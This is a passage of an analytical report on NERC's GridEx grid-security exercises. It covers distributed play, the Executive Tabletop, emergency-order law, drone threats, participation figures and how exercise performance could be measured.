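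Planners can prevent this by agreeing on the main events beforehand, and the E-ISAC's directory helps them find one another. Reliability Coordinators are well placed to organise these agreements because they must respond to many utilities at once and cannot easily follow a different story for each. PJM's planning meeting for outside organisations in May 2025 gave its region one opportunity to do so.

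A shared list of events does not reproduce how a grid behaves. In a real cascading failure, one operator's decision changes the power flows at neighbouring companies within seconds. When companies run separate exercises, that effect reaches the neighbours only if a planner calculates it and passes it on, or if the companies use a connected simulator. GridEx is therefore better for testing plans, communications and decisions inside organisations than for showing whether the whole interconnection would keep running.

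Without central control, the E-ISAC also sees much less of the play directly and has to rely heavily on what planners report afterwards. Those planners chose the events and work alongside the players. They know the company well enough to notice subtle mistakes, but may be reluctant to report a colleague's serious mistake.

The E-ISAC may have restored some central oversight for GridEx VIII. According to SANS, a control cell in the Washington area would manage Distributed Play, monitor it and gather lessons. Sythe, describing the E-ISAC's role nine months earlier, mentioned registration, training, scenario materials, the media website and surveys, but not directing play. Both accounts could be right if the cell monitored the exercise and helped planners, who kept control of their own injects. The cell could hardly have directed every event across so many local versions.

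A sensible compromise would set a few large events and their times for a whole region and leave the rest to local planners. Players would then have a common emergency to discuss, and a small central team could watch how different organisations responded to it. Planners would have slightly less freedom, and a utility that fell behind schedule might have to skip some of its own injects to keep up.

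### What goes wrong

Planners have told NERC that materials arrived late, which is a particular problem because every organisation has to adapt them. A planner cannot choose injects before seeing the event list, or ask the local police to play a part before knowing what that part is. In February 2025, the planners' website for GridEx VIII still listed the scenario narrative, event list and supporting materials as coming soon. Planners still had time before the November exercise, but less than the nine months on the timetable, because companies also had to arrange staff and partners over the summer.

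Participants have also found Move 0 too long. Early clues are realistic, since intruders often spend weeks inside a network before doing any damage. But players are still doing their normal jobs during Move 0, and an analyst following a fictional intrusion for weeks may lose interest or forget the first clues. GridEx VIII's standard version placed Move 0 in the week before play, recent enough for staff to remember what happened.

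Another complaint was that players received too many notifications. A real attack would also produce many messages, and sorting them is part of the test. The volume is a flaw in the exercise when most messages require no decision, because players spend their time clearing them and can miss the one that matters. Planners can check for this by looking at the expected response for each inject. If several in a row have none, planners can probably cut some of them.

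The technical level of the injects has been hard to get right, with some players finding them too simple and others too technical. This is almost unavoidable when the same package goes to large grid operators with specialist cyber teams and to small utilities where one person handles all the IT. NERC's recommendations after GridEx VII, which Sythe summarised for planners, included expanding the cyber and technical parts of the scenario and making sure that other teams and outside responders can understand technical information. More detailed injects would help the specialists, but the control room and the press office would still need someone to explain what the malware means for them.

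Most organisations also brought in few outside partners, with a median of two among those that answered NERC's survey. Security Management's *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks* (2024) notes that gas and telecommunications companies and government agencies did take part in GridEx VII. But a full response could involve the police, the county emergency office, a gas supplier, a phone company, equipment manufacturers and neighbouring utilities, so planners at many companies must have played several of these roles or left them out.

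A planner who pretends to be the sheriff can ask realistic questions and give the control room some practice. But the planner will always answer the phone, and already knows the company's terminology and needs. The utility can learn only from the real sheriff's office that the phone number in its emergency plan is wrong, or that deputies have orders to go somewhere else first. NERC's recommendations after GridEx VII included closer coordination between utilities and state, provincial and local governments.

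## Running the Executive Tabletop

When attackers destroy a substation, control room operators have to keep power flowing through the equipment that still works. The utility's chief executive has to tell customers how long the blackout will last, and may also need to get armed protection for repair crews or run an old power station beyond its pollution limits. A chief executive can do little of this alone, because governments control the police, the army and most of the rules that a utility might have to break.

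NERC therefore ends GridEx with the Executive Tabletop, an invitation-only discussion of strategic and policy issues. A facilitator describes an emergency, and the executives and officials explain what they would do, whom they would call and what legal authority they would need. They don't operate equipment or answer simulated phone calls. The discussion can also skip ahead to some of the hardest decisions, which come weeks after an attack, when a utility is running out of spare transformers or cash.

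### Who attends and how the discussion works

The industry sends chief executives and other senior managers to the tabletop, and governments send senior officials responsible for areas such as energy and security. NERC's *GridEx III Report* (2016) lists engaging senior leaders as one of the four objectives of the 2015 exercise, alongside practising crisis response, improving communication and identifying lessons.

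GridEx is unclassified, as the E-ISAC's then director told state utility regulators (Lawrence, *GridEx IV Update*, 2018). A pipeline manager can therefore attend without a security clearance. But officials cannot reveal secret intelligence or military plans to that audience, so the discussion may understate what a government would know or could do in a real attack.

Brock Long, who headed the Federal Emergency Management Agency from 2017 to 2019, facilitated the 2021 tabletop, according to HSToday. Someone with that background knows how the federal government allocates help after a disaster, and can press utility chiefs and serving officials as an outsider. Executives can easily answer a hard question by promising to coordinate with their partners, so a good facilitator asks who would make the call, what they would request and what they would do if nobody answered.

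The tabletop combines plenary sessions with breakout groups. In a plenary, everyone hears about the same events and can respond to what others propose. But if 200 people shared an hour equally, each would have 18 seconds to speak. Breakout groups give participants time to work through one problem before reporting back.

Reporting back can also expose conflicting assumptions that groups may not notice on their own. For example, electricity executives may plan to restore power once the phone companies have repaired their networks, while the phone companies expect to repair their networks once the power is back.

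HSToday reports that the 2021 tabletop was the first held entirely online. In 2023, some participants met at NERC's Washington office and others joined remotely. Remote access lets more people attend, but it makes private conversations harder, and executives may learn less about each other than they would in person. It also depends on internet connections that an attack might disable.

### From general policy to a regional emergency

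NERC and its partners originally planned GridEx as a tabletop exercise to strengthen coordination between industry and government, according to Ledesma (2021) in Security Magazine. When the first exercise ran in 2011, the executive discussion was a small part of a larger operational event, but it has grown considerably since 2017.

| Year | Attendance | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 42 people | During Distributed Play |
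| 2019 | More than 100 people | During Distributed Play |
| 2021 | Almost 200 people from 88 organisations | Separate day, online |
| 2023 | About 230 people from 75 organisations | Separate day, in person and online |

Texas RE (2024), NERC's regional body in Texas, gave slightly different figures for 2023: more than 200 people from 80 organisations. APPA's total for 2025, more than 370 organisations, covers both parts of GridEx, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table.

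The early tabletops dealt with policy in general terms. In 2019, NERC based the discussion on an emergency in a particular region, with a scenario that engineers could defend. HSToday reports that the scenario involved cyber and physical attacks on electricity and natural gas systems in the north-eastern United States and southern Ontario.

Choosing a region made the questions harder to avoid. When an attack damages particular lines and pipelines in the north-east, participants can work out which power stations would lose fuel and which cities would lose power. If the scenario only said that "the grid" was damaged, everyone could agree that the most important customers should get power first. The technical detail also matters because executives who think the outage could never happen can use that as an excuse to dismiss the decision that follows from it.

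The region extended into Canada, so Canadian companies and officials had to take part for the discussion to be realistic. The scenario also required people from the other industries that utilities depend on. A utility chief could have guessed what a pipeline operator would do, but only the pipeline's own managers could commit it to a plan. After the 2019 exercise, NERC recommended that gas suppliers and pipeline operators join restoration planning and drills, and that utilities coordinate more closely with communications providers, according to Daily Energy Insider.

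A regional scenario is less useful to executives from elsewhere. New England depends heavily on gas from a few pipelines, whereas the Pacific Northwest gets much of its electricity from dams. Executives from Oregon could still learn from a New England scenario's discussion of who may suspend a market, but New England's restoration plan would not work for their grid. Using a different region in each edition would spread the benefit but make it harder to see whether any one region had improved.

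In 2021, NERC moved the tabletop to the day after Distributed Play. Executives and their senior staff could then follow their company's operational exercise without missing the discussion, and bring up problems that had just occurred. But they could no longer make decisions that affected the operators during play. In a real emergency, a chief executive's decision to cut a data link would reach the control room immediately.

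### The 2023 scenario

The 2023 tabletop had four acts, in which participants faced increasingly wide consequences of an attack. Texas RE lists three main features of the scenario: control centres lost the data they normally exchange, energy markets were disrupted for a long time, and attacks on substations cut off grid power to oil and gas facilities.

The severity was deliberate. "We actually do try to break the grid," Manny Cancel, then head of the E-ISAC, told Security Management. Cancel wanted participants to confront questions they could avoid if the simulated grid recovered by itself, about communication with the government and which customers should get power back first.

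Telemetry is the stream of readings that control centres receive from equipment and share with their neighbours, including the flow on each major line and the output of each large generator. Without shared telemetry, a Reliability Coordinator may not notice that a line in the next state is overloaded, and balancing authorities can't easily check whether the right amount of power is crossing their borders.

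Operators can ask field staff to read instruments and report by phone, but that is slow, so they would probably also reduce the power flowing between regions and run extra generators nearby. This gives them more margin for error, but it costs more and may mean cutting off some customers before anything has visibly failed. Executives have to decide how much expense and disruption to accept. If they wait for proof that the situation is dangerous, they may not get it until a cascading failure begins, as in 2003, when operators in Ohio had also lost track of their system's condition.

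They also need to decide who can reconnect the data links. One company may consider its computers clean while its neighbour fears they will spread malware. In the tabletop, the two companies can discover they would require different evidence that the computers are clean.

**Suspending electricity markets.** PJM and similar grid operators choose which power stations run, partly by holding auctions. These set new prices every five minutes and require up-to-date information about demand, power lines and generators. If that information is missing or false, the grid operator may have to suspend the market and tell each power station directly how much to produce.

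A suspension is mainly a technical problem on the first day, since electricity can keep flowing while accountants work out the bills. After several weeks, it becomes a financial problem, because generators have to buy fuel and their suppliers may refuse to deliver more until they are paid. Companies therefore need a temporary price, a way to settle bills and some assurance that regulators will not reverse the payments later. FERC and the market operators would both have to act.

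Australia faced a milder version of this in June 2022, when its market operator suspended the wholesale market in the eastern and southern states for nine days. Available generation had run short during a period of high fuel prices and price caps. The operator's computers still worked, and it already had rules for setting prices and compensating generators. In the 2023 tabletop, American and Canadian executives had to imagine a longer disruption with much less reliable information. Daily Energy Insider reports that NERC's recommendations afterwards included better arrangements for running the grid during long market failures.

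After a large blackout, engineers cannot always reconnect the most important customers first. They start power stations that can run without outside electricity, then energise a path of lines to other stations, adding customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand equal. A hospital at the end of a destroyed line may have to wait even if it is a high priority.

But when the wires allow several options, someone still has to choose. Suppose there is enough power for only one of three sites: a gas-processing plant, an export terminal for liquefied natural gas, or a city's water works. Restoring the gas plant first may help power stations restart, which could bring everyone's power back sooner. The terminal may supply an ally that has no other source of fuel. The city may run out of clean water in a day. A utility can estimate how much power each site needs, but it has no special expertise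 in weighing an ally's need for fuel against a city's need for water.

Government officials can make that judgement with more legitimacy, but they need information from the companies. They also need to agree among themselves, because if every department puts all of its own sites in the top category, the utility has to choose between them. A useful result from the tabletop would be a short ranked list of sites with the reasons for each ranking, so that operators could adjust it if they couldn't reach some of the sites.

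Industry and government would need working phones to make any of these decisions together. The recommendations therefore also covered backup voice and data communications, and closer coordination between industry and the federal governments, according to Daily Energy Insider. The participants met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations.

### Grid security emergency orders

Some of the choices in these tabletops could fall to the US Secretary of Energy. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in December 2015, allows the secretary to order emergency measures once the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing. The emergency can be a cyber attack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm that threatens the reliability of critical parts of the grid. The president can declare one before the damage occurs if the danger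 is imminent.

The secretary may issue an order without a hearing or advance notice. The order can apply to NERC, its regional bodies, or any owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure in the United States. It lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it if the president confirms in writing that the emergency or the need for the measures continues.

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult FERC, the ESCC, the companies concerned and the Canadian and Mexican authorities, as far as is practicable. During a fast cyber attack, the secretary might have time for only one phone call, and that call might not include the company that knows why the planned measure would fail. An American order also has no force in Ontario, even if it changes the flow of power there.

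An order might require a utility to break a reliability standard or run a power station beyond its pollution permit. Section 215A and a related provision protect the utility from penalties for breaches necessary to comply with the order, unless it acts with gross negligence. The act does not expressly protect a utility from every claim by a private customer. If a factory loses a week's production because the secretary directed its power to a military base, the factory may still sue, and a court would have to decide whether the utility is liable.

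A company's operators and lawyers therefore want different things from the wording of an order. Operators want the secretary to specify the result and leave the method to them. An order to keep a particular base supplied lets them choose a safe route, while an order to close a named circuit breaker could send power into a damaged line. Lawyers want enough detail to show that each action was necessary to comply. A workable order might name the companies, the site, the amount of power and the end date, state which rules the companies may break, and leave the switching to the Reliability Coordinator.

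Companies also want to know who will pay. The act requires FERC to give them a way to recover substantial and prudent costs that existing rates do not cover. When an order protects the power supply to a designated military facility, the facility must pay the full extra cost.

No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so the secretary has apparently never issued one of these orders. The secretary also has an older emergency power, section 202(c) of the same act, which needs no declaration by the president. In May 2025, the Department of Energy used it to keep a coal-fired power station in Michigan open beyond its planned closing date. That experience helps with questions such as cost recovery, but keeping one power station open is much simpler than telling several companies which customers to cut off during an attack.

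### Rehearsing a power that nobody has used

An exercise is one of the few ways to find faults in a law like this before it is needed. The executives met for GridEx IV in November 2017, two months before the Department of Energy published its final procedures for issuing the orders. NERC then recommended that the ESCC develop processes for handling the orders, according to Daily Energy Insider.

A tabletop can walk participants through each step of using the power. An official explains what evidence the president would need and who would prepare the declaration. The Department of Energy then presents a draft order, and each company explains what its staff would do on receiving it. If one utility would cut off a whole city while another would ask for clarification, the draft is too vague. If a Canadian participant points out that the order would overload a line in Ontario, the department knows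 whom to consult before it issues a real order.

Participants can then rewrite the order and keep the new version as a template. Finding the ambiguity in an exercise is much better than finding it during an attack, because the simulated order has no legal force, so a mistake harms nobody. The people who would send and receive a real order also meet in advance.

But a discussion is only weak evidence of how participants would behave in a real emergency. A chief executive can promise in a meeting to black out a city to keep a military base powered, without facing the city's mayor or residents. The president is not in the room, so nobody learns whether a declaration would take ten minutes or two days. Executives also cannot test their companies' backup equipment in a meeting.

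Operational drills can test some of this. The Department of Energy could send utilities a simulated order outside office hours, through the channels it would use in an emergency, and measure how long the order takes to reach each control room. Operators could then use a simulator to work out whether they could comply. Such a drill would show whether the process works, but not whether the president and the secretary would use it wisely.

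### Drones and the 2025 tabletop

In the 2025 tabletop, drone attacks on a nuclear station's switchyard and a transformer station forced operators to cut off large numbers of customers, according to Unmanned Airspace. Damage to the switchyard can stop the nuclear station from delivering electricity and cut off the outside power that normally runs its cooling pumps. Emergency diesel generators can take over the pumps, but operators then urgently need to restore the outside power.

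Utilities have very little authority to stop drones before they arrive. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying one can be a serious federal crime. Jamming its radio signals can break communications law. Even detecting drones can raise legal questions, because some equipment intercepts the signals between a drone and its pilot. Participants said that government agencies had published a variety of guidance on these legal issues, and they wanted the agencies to consolidate it.

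NERC spokesperson Kimberly Mielcarek told Utility Dive that the Federal Aviation Administration grants very few exceptions, and that the restrictions and penalties make utilities reluctant to act against drones in flight. Utilities use detection equipment to learn what traffic is normal near important sites. They can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late", Mielcarek said.

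NERC recommended that the US and Canadian governments work with industry to identify technology that companies can legally use, and clarify what help is available during an attack. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, is seeking further changes that would let companies limit drone flights near critical sites and intercept drones that enter their airspace.

Some of these sites already have guards, while the police may be half an hour away. A drone flying at 40 miles an hour covers the last mile in 90 seconds. But a guard may not be able to tell an attacker from a hobbyist, and a drone the guard hits can fall on a transformer and damage it. Jamming can also disrupt other people's communications. These risks are a good reason to require training and approved equipment, but they do not justify leaving utilities unsure which detectors they may buy.

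Congress widened the government's powers in December 2025, a month after the exercise, through an annual defence law that created a framework for state and local police to detect, track and stop credible drone threats. Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, an airspace security company, told Utility Dive that this should make it more practical for utilities to work with local authorities. The police still need to reach the site in time with the right equipment, which is difficult at a remote substation with no staff.

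ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* gives two other recommendations from the 2025 exercise. The first is that American and Canadian military installations should work with the industry to establish how much reliable power critical defence sites need and what threatens it. The second is that Reliability Coordinators and the ESCC should improve how they communicate in a large emergency. Both probably came from the tabletop, since they concern relations between senior people in different organisations. The recommendation on military sites also continues the 2023 discussion of priorities, because a utility can't sensibly place a base on a restoration list without knowing how long the base's own generators will last.

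Drones already fly over nuclear sites often enough to give the police and the industry practice in responding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) logged one such incident at the Byron station in Illinois on 24 March 2026, three weeks after NERC published its recommendations. Staff saw a drone over the protected area at about 11:10 p.m. and contacted the FBI, the aviation authorities and the county sheriff. Almost an hour later, security officers and police identified two drones. The flights continued until 1:30 a.m., and the NRC mentions no attempt to bring the drones down.

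## What the reports show about participation and performance

NERC publishes a report some months after each GridEx, with recommendations and participation figures. These reports are the main public record of the exercise, and they contain much more information about who took part than about how well anyone performed. Their evidence on Distributed Play comes largely from the After-Action Survey, a questionnaire that NERC asks planners to complete after play ends.

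### Organisations and people

The number of participating organisations grew through the first five editions, fell in 2021 and 2023, and partly recovered in 2025. The main figures below are NERC's, and the last column gives other published counts.

| Edition | Organisations | People | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx 2011 | 75 | — | — |
| GridEx II (2013) | 234 | More than 2,000 | Nearly 10,000 people (press) |
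| GridEx III (2015) | 364 | About 4,400 | — |
| GridEx IV (2017) | 450 | 6,500 | More than 370 organisations (NERC, 2019) |
| GridEx V (2019) | 526 | 7,000 | More than 425 organisations (NERC, 2019) |
| GridEx VI (2021) | 293 | More than 700 planners; players not included | — |
| GridEx VII (2023) | 252 | 15,487 (estimate) | — |
| GridEx VIII (2025) | More than 370 | — | — |

NERC has published two different totals of participating organisations for both 2017 and 2019. Daily Energy Insider's *NERC identifies recommendations, lessons learned GridEx IV grid security exercise* gives about 450 for 2017, based on NERC's report. But when the 2019 exercise opened that November, NERC put the 2017 total at more than 370 and announced a record of more than 425. Its later charts show 450 for 2017 and 526 for 2019.

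Late registrations could explain the change for 2019, but not for 2017, because NERC was still using the lower figure two years after that exercise. The higher total exceeds the lower one by a little over a fifth in both years, so NERC may have counted different groups for the two totals, perhaps leaving observers out of the lower one.

NERC's 2025 figure of more than 370 came out in the week of the exercise, as did the 2019 figure of 425. Participation in 2025 was about 13 percent below 425 but 30 percent below 526, so the choice of total affects how complete the recovery looks.

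The counts of people are even harder to compare. Nettler (2013), in *Attacks Shut Down American Power Grid ... In Massive War Game*, quotes the journalist Matthew Wald's figure of nearly 10,000 engineers, security specialists, executives and FBI agents for the 2013 exercise, about five times NERC's total. Wald may have included unregistered people whom companies brought in on the day. The figure NERC announced for 2021, more than 700, covers the planners who led their organisations' participation but not the players.

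### The estimate of 15,487 players

NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* announced that more than 15,000 people took part in 2023. That would be more than twice as many people as in 2019, from fewer than half as many organisations. RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* accordingly reported in a subheading that individual participation had grown.

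The report presents the total of 15,487 players as an estimate, but NERC left that caveat out of its press release. Seventy survey respondents said how many players their organisation had, and NERC multiplied the average by 252, the number of registered organisations.

NERC's estimate of 15,487 players across 252 organisations is about 61.5 per organisation, so the 70 respondents must have reported about 4,302 players. NERC assumed that the other 182 organisations had teams of the same average size, which added about 11,185 uncounted people. If *m* is the true average for those 182 organisations, the total is 4,302 + 182*m*.

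| Average team among the 182 that did not answer | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 61.5, the same as respondents | 15,487 |
| About 31, half as many | 9,900 |
| About 15, a quarter as many | 7,100 |
| 13.3, the average for all organisations in 2019 | 6,700 |
| 5 | 5,200 |
| 0 | 4,302 |

If the missing organisations averaged fewer than about 15 players, the 2023 total was below the 7,000 reported for 2019.

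Non-respondents probably had smaller teams, because a company with a large planning team can spare someone to fill in a survey more easily than a company with one planner. Some registered organisations may also have dropped out before play and had nothing to report. But a few large companies may not have responded because their lawyers advised against it, which would make the true total higher.

A few big teams can also change the average a lot. Suppose one respondent had 1,000 players. If its planner had not returned the form, the average for the other 69 would have been about 48, and the estimate for the whole exercise would have fallen by more than 3,400 people, to about 12,100.

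NERC could reduce this problem by estimating large and small organisations separately. If, for example, the 70 respondents were 40 large utilities with 100 players each and 30 small organisations with 10 each, they would have 4,300 players, almost exactly the number NERC's respondents reported. If the full list of 252 contained 60 large utilities and 192 small organisations, the correct estimate would be 60 × 100 + 192 × 10, or 7,920, while multiplying the overall average by 252 would give 15,480. NERC knows which organisations registered, so it could do this calculation with the real numbers. It could also call 20 or 30 of the organisations that did not answer and ask how many people played.

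None of this proves that 15,487 is too high. Companies may well have involved more staff, and NERC's earlier totals were probably too low if they counted only people who had registered by name. Wald's figure for 2013 works out at about 43 people per organisation, much closer to the 2023 average than to the 13 implied by NERC's total for 2019. But NERC obtained the 2019 and 2023 figures in different ways, so we can't tell from them whether individual participation rose or fell.

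### The fall after 2019

Participation fell 44 percent, from 526 organisations in 2019 to 293 in 2021. The number of utilities fell by a third, from 254 to 171. The number of government agencies and other bodies fell by more than half, from 249 to 105, and accounted for more than 60 percent of the total decline.

NERC introduced new registration rules for 2021, which can lower the total even if everyone still takes part. If a holding company registers once instead of separately for each of its five utilities, NERC counts four fewer organisations, although the same people take part. The total also falls if a county emergency office joins as a utility's guest instead of registering itself. The rules could therefore explain part of the fall among both utilities and public bodies, but the published totals do not show how much.

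The pandemic also reduced participation. In the spring of 2020, some grid operators had control-room staff live on site to protect them from infection, and companies were still limiting contact between shifts well into 2021. Utilities normally begin planning for GridEx about a year ahead, so they had to decide during one of the worst periods of the pandemic whether to commit staff to the 2021 exercise. State and local emergency managers were then organising testing and vaccination, which may be why participation fell faster among public bodies than among utilities.

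In 2023, participation fell by another 41 organisations, or 14 percent, to what RTO Insider describes as the lowest level since 2013. Neither the pandemic nor the new registration rules explain this drop well, because the World Health Organization had declared the global health emergency over that May and the rules had already applied to the previous exercise. Unless NERC tightened its rules again, some organisations that could have taken part chose not to, or had lost the habit after missing 2021.

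The rebound in 2025 also suggests that organisations really had withdrawn, and that workload was one reason. SecurityWeek (2025) attributes the increase of nearly 50 percent partly to the new, more accessible ways of taking part. NRECA counted 42 more participating electric cooperatives than in 2023, which is over a third of the roughly 120 organisations that GridEx gained.

However, each organisation counts once in the 2025 total, whether it chose one of the lighter options or had 200 people responding to injects for two days. Separate totals for the full exercise, GridEx-in-a-Box and the ready-made tabletop would show whether participation in the full exercise had recovered.

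The best way to distinguish withdrawals from the effects of rule changes would be to compare the names of participants in 2019 and 2021. This would show which utilities had disappeared and which had merely registered under a parent company. Outsiders cannot make the comparison because NERC keeps the names confidential.

### Who was missing in 2023

No state energy office registered for GridEx VII. In most states, these offices write the plan for fuel and power shortages, and they advise the governor on emergency measures such as letting fuel lorry drivers exceed their normal hours. A 2021 federal law made some of the states' energy funding depend on having such a plan. By not registering, the offices missed a chance to find out whether utilities knew what was in the plans and whom to call about them.

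No gas-only or water-only companies registered. Gas fuelled about 43 percent of American electricity generation in 2023, so losing a pipeline can quickly disrupt the electricity supply. Water companies need power for their pumps and treatment works, and many have backup generators that run for only a few days without refuelling.

NERC nevertheless listed gas and telecommunications companies among the participants in 2023. Several explanations could reconcile this with the registration figures. Some companies sell both gas and electricity, and would count as electric utilities. Others may have attended only the Executive Tabletop, or joined a utility's local play without registering. When one company sells both, its gas staff probably share the control room's emergency plan, so working with them is a less demanding test of cooperation than working with a separate pipeline company would be.

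Natural gas, water and wastewater, and telecommunications organisations took part in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Their participation filled an important gap from the previous exercise, but a list of industries does not show how many companies took part or whether they did so for two days. One water company in Ohio would be enough to put water on the list, even if its participation did not help utilities in Texas.

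### How much of the industry takes part

The percentage of eligible organisations that took part cannot be calculated exactly, because there is no fixed list of who could join. Utilities can register themselves and invite suppliers, police forces and local agencies. The best available denominator is the number of American utilities. Auburn University's *Powering Through Requires Securing the Grid* (2023) quotes a figure of 3,000 companies serving the country's power stations, substations and high-voltage lines, while FERC staff count nearly 3,500 utility organisations.

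On those figures, the 254 utilities in GridEx V were between 7 and 8.5 percent of all American utilities, and the 171 in GridEx VI were between 5 and 6 percent. These percentages are slightly too high because some participants were Canadian and the totals count only American utilities. If all 370 organisations in the 2025 exercise had been American utilities, coverage would have been at most about 12 percent. The true share must be lower because the 370 include government agencies and companies from other industries. Among the roughly 900 electric cooperatives, coverage was about 9 percent, up from 4 percent in 2023.

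These percentages understate GridEx's reach because utilities vary widely in size. The US Energy Information Administration counted 168 investor-owned utilities in 2017, which together served 72 percent of the country's electricity customers. If all of these utilities and no others joined GridEx, it would include only about 6 percent of companies but still cover that 72 percent of customers. The Reliability Coordinators, which together oversee the whole high-voltage grid, also take part.

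The share of customers whose utility took part would be a much better measure, and NERC could calculate it from its registration list without naming anyone. Customer share is an imperfect measure of risk, because a company that owns a critical substation may have no retail customers. NERC could therefore also publish the share of generating capacity and high-voltage lines that participants own.

### What the surveys can support

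NERC received 57 survey responses after the 2021 exercise and 82 after the 2023 one. If each came from a different organisation, the response rates were 19 percent and 33 percent. Respondents in both years gave the exercise high satisfaction scores.

Two-thirds or more of the organisations did not respond, so those scores are a poor guide to participants as a whole. If 90 percent of the 82 respondents in 2023 were satisfied, for example, that would be 74 organisations. The other 170 could all have been satisfied or all dissatisfied, so the share among all participants could be anywhere from 29 to 97 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but planners who enjoyed the exercise, or had the time to do it properly, were probably more willing to answer questions about it.

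The same problem affects comparisons between the two years. Responses rose by 25 while the number of organisations fell by 41, so different kinds of organisation may have answered. A higher score in 2023 could mean that NERC improved the exercise, or that the organisations with the most complaints stopped taking part.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of performance. One planner might rate an exercise highly because it showed that the control room could not reach anyone by satellite phone, and the company found this fault before a real attack. Another might rate an exercise just as highly because the injects were easy and everyone finished on time, despite learning nothing important.

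The surveys are more useful for identifying faults than for measuring overall performance. If five planners complain that materials arrived late, the problem is real for at least those five, and the E-ISAC can fix it without knowing how many others had it. But the surveys cannot support a claim like "most utilities communicated well", because even if the planners who answered are right about their own companies, the worst communicators might be among those NERC did not hear from.

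### Objectives that an organiser can easily meet

Daily Energy Insider's *NERC argues for greater coordination, review of emergency response plans nationwide* (2020) reports that NERC judged GridEx V to have achieved six of its seven objectives: practising response plans, widening the response across localities and regions, involving the industries that electricity depends on, improving communication, bringing in senior leaders and collecting lessons. NERC had only partial success with the seventh, increasing participation by supply chain companies such as equipment manufacturers.

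Several of these objectives describe holding an exercise, so they can be met even if participants perform badly. A utility exercises its response plan when staff try to follow it, even if the plan turns out to be useless. NERC engages senior leaders when they attend, and it can gather lessons even if almost everything goes wrong.

"Improve communication" is different because it requires a change. To test whether communication improved, NERC would need to take the same measurement before and after the exercise, such as how long a utility takes to warn its neighbours and get a reply. Without that, the judgement is presumably based on the impressions of organisers and participants.

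The supply chain objective was the easiest to check, because NERC could count how many suppliers had joined. It was also the only objective that NERC did not mark as fully achieved. NERC deserves credit for publishing that result, but an organiser would probably grade itself more generously on objectives without a numerical measure.

A better objective would state who should do what and by when. For example, NERC could aim for 90 percent of participating control rooms to reach their Reliability Coordinator within 15 minutes of losing their ordinary phones. If only 60 percent did, the exercise would still have been worth holding, but NERC could not describe the objective as achieved.

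### What nobody observes

No one from NERC watches the exercise inside each company, so its reports depend on what planners choose to tell it. The control cell that SANS described for 2025 could at most follow messages between organisations and speak to planners by phone. Its staff were in Washington and couldn't see, for example, an operator in Nebraska misread a display or a manager spend 40 minutes looking for the emergency plan.

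NERC collected fuller evidence in 2011, when it combined questionnaires with interviews and the observations of exercise controllers. Each method can correct the others. For example, a player may write on a questionnaire that the company warned everyone promptly, but a controller may have seen that the message went to the wrong address. An interviewer can then ask why, and perhaps learn that the company's contact list was two years old.

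The combination may help explain how NERC could tell in 2011 that utilities shared much less information with NERC and the government than with one another. Controllers can establish such a pattern because they follow messages across many companies, while a single planner sees only one company's messages.

The early method was not independent of the organiser, and it is harder to use at a larger scale. Interviewing all 252 organisations in GridEx VII would have taken one person more than 12 working weeks, at two hours each including writing up the notes.

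Instead of interviewing everyone, NERC could pick 25 organisations at random before the exercise, with extra places for large utilities, and send an observer to each one that agreed. The observers would use the same short form to record when staff noticed a problem, whom they told and how long the reply took. Some companies would refuse, and NERC could publish how many. Observing even 15 companies would show performance better than a satisfaction score from 82.

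Neighbouring utilities could also exchange observers. An experienced operator would notice mistakes that a consultant might miss, and would learn from the visit. Utilities that compete in the same wholesale market might object to having a rival in the control room, so the exchange would probably work best between utilities that do not compete and that sign confidentiality agreements.

### Publishing results or keeping them private

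The utility associations that want NERC to tie its spending to measurable performance would find few useful measures in the GridEx reports, where the most prominent one is attendance. Emphasising attendance encourages the E-ISAC to recruit more organisations, which is useful, but does not directly reward it for making the exercise harder or helping participants improve. Published performance measures would let customers and legislators see whether utilities that had practised for a decade responded any better than newcomers.

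Such measures would also help utilities. A company that takes 50 minutes to switch to its backup control centre has little idea whether that is good. If it knew that half of comparable companies had done it in under 30 minutes, its operations manager would have a strong argument for more training.

The case for confidentiality is strongest for details about individual companies. It would help an attacker to know which utility has no working backup phones or which control room ignores warnings from its neighbours. Companies would also stop volunteering this information if they expected it to be published. A bad enough statistic could prompt a new standard even if it were anonymous.

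Other exercises and regulators have made different choices about what to disclose. CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After-Action Report* (2022), on a federal exercise for more than 2,000 people from governments and private companies, lists the participants in an annex. GridEx copied the design of its first exercise from the Cyber Storm series but is less open about names. The comparison is not exact, because NERC enforces reliability standards against the utilities it invites, while CISA, which runs Cyber Storm, does not. A list of participants also shows only which companies took part, not how well they performed.

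In a voluntary exercise, a list of participants also identifies the companies that stayed away. Some companies might join to avoid embarrassment, or do only the minimum needed to be listed. NERC could start by letting each participant decide whether to be listed, since many utilities already tell local journalists that they are taking part.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and has long published an indicator for each nuclear power station, based on how often staff make key emergency decisions correctly and on time, including in drills. But it withholds the details of mock armed attacks and gives the public only general results. This seems sensible because residents need to know whether a station would warn them promptly, while an account of how mock attackers got past the guards would mainly help real attackers. The commission can have on-site inspectors check its figures,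 which NERC cannot do in GridEx.

The best compromise for GridEx would be to publish results for groups of organisations without naming any of them. For example, NERC could report the median time large utilities took to warn a Reliability Coordinator, and how many of them supplied a figure. NERC would need to set a minimum group size, because the United States has only twelve Reliability Coordinator areas, and reporting that one Reliability Coordinator in the west had failed a test would come close to naming it.

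The bigger technical obstacle is that planners adapt the scenario. If one utility loses a single phone line and another loses every phone and its internet connection, their response times are not comparable. For comparable results, NERC would have to give every participant in the full exercise one or two identical injects and let planners change the rest. An unannounced call to each control room's backup phone would be a good candidate, because the result is easy to record and depends little on company size.

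Some utilities would charge their satellite phones the night before the exercise and then neglect them for the next two years. NERC could guard against this by placing the call on a random day in the months around GridEx. It could also repeat the same test at the next GridEx so that the results were comparable.

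## What happened to the recommendations

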